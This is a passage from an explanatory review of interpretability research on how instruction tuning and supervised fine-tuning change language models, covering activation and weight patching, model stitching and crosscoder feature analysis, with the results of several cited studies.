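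Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers can process a familiar instruction such as "answer in JSON" before any tuning, and that the tuned late layers can build on the result. A nonsense code means nothing to the base model, so the tuned early layers have to learn what it stands for. If so, tuning on ordinary instructions reuses the base model's existing understanding of them. Hewitt and colleagues' results with three hand-written rules also suggest this, since everything in the replies that related to the request had to come from the base model.

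The shift between the two columns is the evidence for reuse, but the separate values are harder to explain. If tuning on ordinary language had left early processing unchanged, C should have been near zero in the "ordinary language" column. For Llama it was strongly negative, so the tuned late layers added much more after base states than after tuned ones. Perhaps the tuned early layers had already made the right token likely, and the late layers had less to add.

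The size of Qwen's shift also depends on which token the test compares with the right one. When Zhou counted only the right token's logit, Qwen's shift fell to 2.15, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 5.05, while Llama's stayed at 4.13.

Real instruction tuning must involve more than this reuse. Released assistants also receive instructions in ordinary language, yet C was clearly positive in all five released pairs. Those models learned far more than four forms of answer, and their late layers evidently came to rely on changes in the early ones.

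Qwen's developers put instruction data into pretraining, so even the base model may have learned to process such requests from examples written for assistants. Repeating the experiment on a model trained on historical text, such as Talkie, would show whether ordinary text is enough, although the test would need answer formats older than JSON.

### Swapping weights instead of states

A part of the network can matter in activation patching merely because it passes on a signal from elsewhere. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, therefore copied the weights of one small part of a tuned model into its base model, left the input unchanged, and checked whether the base model moved towards the tuned model's behaviour.

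The parts were attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and neurons, which are single units in the blocks that process each token's state separately. To judge the result, Sun and colleagues needed an internal sign that a model had registered an instruction. They ran the tuned model with and without an instruction, such as one to write in capital letters, and averaged the difference between its states. Then they measured how closely a model's state pointed in that direction:

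share restored = (similarity after the swap − base similarity) / (tuned similarity − base similarity)

If the base model's similarity is 0.2, the tuned model's is 0.6, and swapping one part raises the base model's to 0.3, that swap closes a quarter of the gap.

The main experiments used three pairs of Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and six kinds of IFEval instruction. Exchanging states pointed mostly to attention heads in the middle layers, while exchanging weights pointed mostly to neurons in the early layers. Sun and colleagues infer that early neurons start the signal, middle heads collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text.

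They tested this account on the capital-letters task. Disabling a few of the middle heads in the tuned model badly damaged its performance, but putting the same heads into the base model restored little. Those heads seem necessary for the behaviour but not a source of it. Disabling the early neurons also hurt the tuned model, and transplanting them helped the base model much more than transplanting the heads did.

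When Sun and colleagues transplanted only the top-ranked 5% of heads and neurons from the tuned models, the base models gained a substantial part of the tuned models' ability to follow the six kinds of instruction. The neurons important for one kind of instruction usually helped most with that kind, so instruction-following may not be located in a single part of the network.

The choice of tasks limits how far this result extends. Sun and colleagues left out the remaining IFEval instructions because their internal directions were too weak to use, and instructions without a clear direction may work differently inside the model. They also state that what counts as a "source" depends on which two models are compared and the size of the parts swapped. Scoring one part at a time could miss parts that work only together, and disabling a small group of early neurons caused a sudden collapse that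 no single neuron explained.

The ranking of neurons is less certain in large models. Testing every neuron in the 13-billion-parameter model by a real swap would take about 20 days on the researchers' hardware, so they used a gradient-based estimate that takes 28 seconds. The estimate and the exact ranking shared 80% of their top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model, but only 49% in the largest.

Looking only for the weights that changed most could mislead, though it would be easier. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning changed weights and hidden states most in the last layers. They then swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B. Replacing the last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These results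 give no sign that the layers that changed most mattered most for MMLU, but the differences are so small that they could be noise, and MMLU is a poor test of instruction-following.

### Which tokens carry the difference

Patching can also separate the text a model reads from the question it answers. Laubrock used this to study why fine-tuned models had become worse at telling human-written German texts from AI-written ones. He measured sensitivity with d′, which is zero when a model's answers don't distinguish the two kinds of text and negative when they tend to reverse the two.

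In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning lowered d′ from −0.12 to −0.50 on textbook summaries. Laubrock exchanged the states of the summary tokens between the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning, at 12 layers, and the difference did not transfer at any of them. Exchanging the states of the tokens after the summary, which contained the question and the cue for an answer, transferred all of it by layer 12. Fine-tuning therefore did the damage by changing how the model used its representation of the text to answer, rather than by changing the representation itself.

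The result did not fully hold in Apertus, another open model, where the states of the text carried part of the difference in the lower layers. It also did not hold when Laubrock gave OLMo 2 a different task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Fine-tuning raised d′ on this task from 0.34 to 3.09 on 100 pairs of statements. Inserting the fine-tuned model's states for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of that improvement.

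The base model had most of the information it needed to judge these statements. A simple classifier trained on its internal states at the end of the prompt could separate every true negated statement from its false partner, although the model's answers barely reflected the distinction. This is evidence of an ability that comparing answers would have missed, but it doesn't prove that the base model could have used the information, because a classifier can pick up patterns that don't affect the model's answers.

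Laubrock also joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other, a technique called model stitching. These are some results for Apertus on the textbook summaries:

| Lower layers | Upper layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| First 8 from base | Other 24 from fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 from fine-tuned | Other 24 from base | −0.50 |
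| First 1 from fine-tuned | Other 31 from base | 0.73 |

If each layer simply contributed its share of the change, every hybrid would fall between −0.04 and 0.43. The last two are far outside that range, one above it and one below. Across all the splits, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids were reliably outside the range between the two models they came from.

Stitching doesn't disturb every judgment. When Laubrock repeated it on statements of fact, which fine-tuning had hardly affected, only 1 of 28 hybrids fell reliably outside the range. But both models judged those statements well, whereas their judgments of authorship were close to chance. Near chance, a small disturbance can reorder the answers. He notes that a better control would be a near-chance judgment that fine-tuning had not changed. He also cautions that stitching shows which layers' weights can transfer the difference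 to another network, but the model may compute the difference elsewhere.

### Features that look new

Instead of exchanging states, researchers can break them down into features and look for ones that only the tuned model has. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this with a crosscoder, a small network that learns one dictionary of features for two models. Leaving out a constant, it approximates their states as

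base state ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base)

chat state ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat)

Here fⱼ is the strength of feature j on a given token, and dⱼ is the feature's direction. The strength is the same for both models, but each model has its own direction. A feature might represent a request for a summary. If its direction in the base model has length zero, the crosscoder does not use the feature for that model. Earlier researchers had suggested that fine-tuning introduced such features.

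A standard crosscoder found 3,176 of these "chat-only" features in Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues showed that most of them were artefacts of how the crosscoder learns. Its training penalises long directions to keep explanations simple, so if a feature matters only slightly in the base model, shrinking its base direction to zero can give a lower loss than representing it accurately. The crosscoder may also use different features for the same concept in the base and chat models, which makes an old concept look new.

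Their control, called latent scaling, goes back to the models' actual states. It takes the feature's chat direction and finds the multiple β that best accounts for each model's states:

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. For example, a hypothetical feature with a base direction of zero might have multiples of 0.8 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. Its ratio of 0.8 would show that the base model already had the feature. Calculating separate ratios for the part of the state that the crosscoder reproduced and the part it missed shows which of the two artefacts occurred.

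Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and has no penalty on length. Most of its chat-only features passed the control. Many were also easy to interpret, such as one that activates when a user states something false and another that activates on questions about the model's feelings.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, they changed the base model's states and let the chat model's later layers finish the computation. They then measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. Switching every feature from its base direction to its chat direction reduced this distance by 59% over whole responses and by 78% near the start. Before the switch, the distance was more than three times as large near the start, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that tuning changes the opening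 of a reply most.

Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's state that the crosscoder could not reproduce closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. A list of chat-only features therefore leaves out much of what tuning changed, even after the artefacts are removed.

About 40% of the chat-only features responded mainly to the chat template's markers. Replacing the base model's states at those markers alone closed about as much of the gap as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Some of this may reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the markers, which confused the larger Gemma 2 9B base model in *Base LLMs refuse too*. But Laubrock's prompts had no template, and the difference still ended up in the tokens between the text and the answer. The place where the prompt sets the task may be what matters, whether the prompt uses special markers or an ordinary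 question.

A feature that passes the control may still have existed before fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text. For example, a base model might already have a refusal feature that responds to a story about a stubborn clerk, and fine-tuning might only connect that feature to dangerous requests.

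### From a location to a cause

Finding the layers that carry the difference between two checkpoints doesn't show which part of the training caused it.

Laubrock located a change that fine-tuning made within OLMo 2, but couldn't identify the data that caused it. He searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune the model and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. This fits his finding that fine-tuning improved judgments of negated statements and worsened judgments of authorship. But when he fine-tuned the base model on 20,000 of those conversations, its authorship judgments didn't show the same decline. On the textbook summaries, d′ stayed at −0.12, compared with −0.50 for the official version. The decline could have come from the other 98% of the conversations, or from the official run training all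 the weights instead of a LoRA.

To show what caused an internal change, researchers have to vary the suspected cause during training and compare the resulting models. Zhou's nonsense-code experiment does this for the wording of requests, and crossed training experiments could do the same for a dataset or training stage.

Hybrids also need their own controls, because their late layers receive states they didn't receive in training. A poor result may therefore come from this mismatch instead of a missing ability. Researchers can check the software by putting a model's own states back into it, and Zhou's hybrids passed that check exactly. But the check doesn't measure how much mixing two models harms performance. To measure that, researchers need a task of similar difficulty on which the two original models perform equally well.
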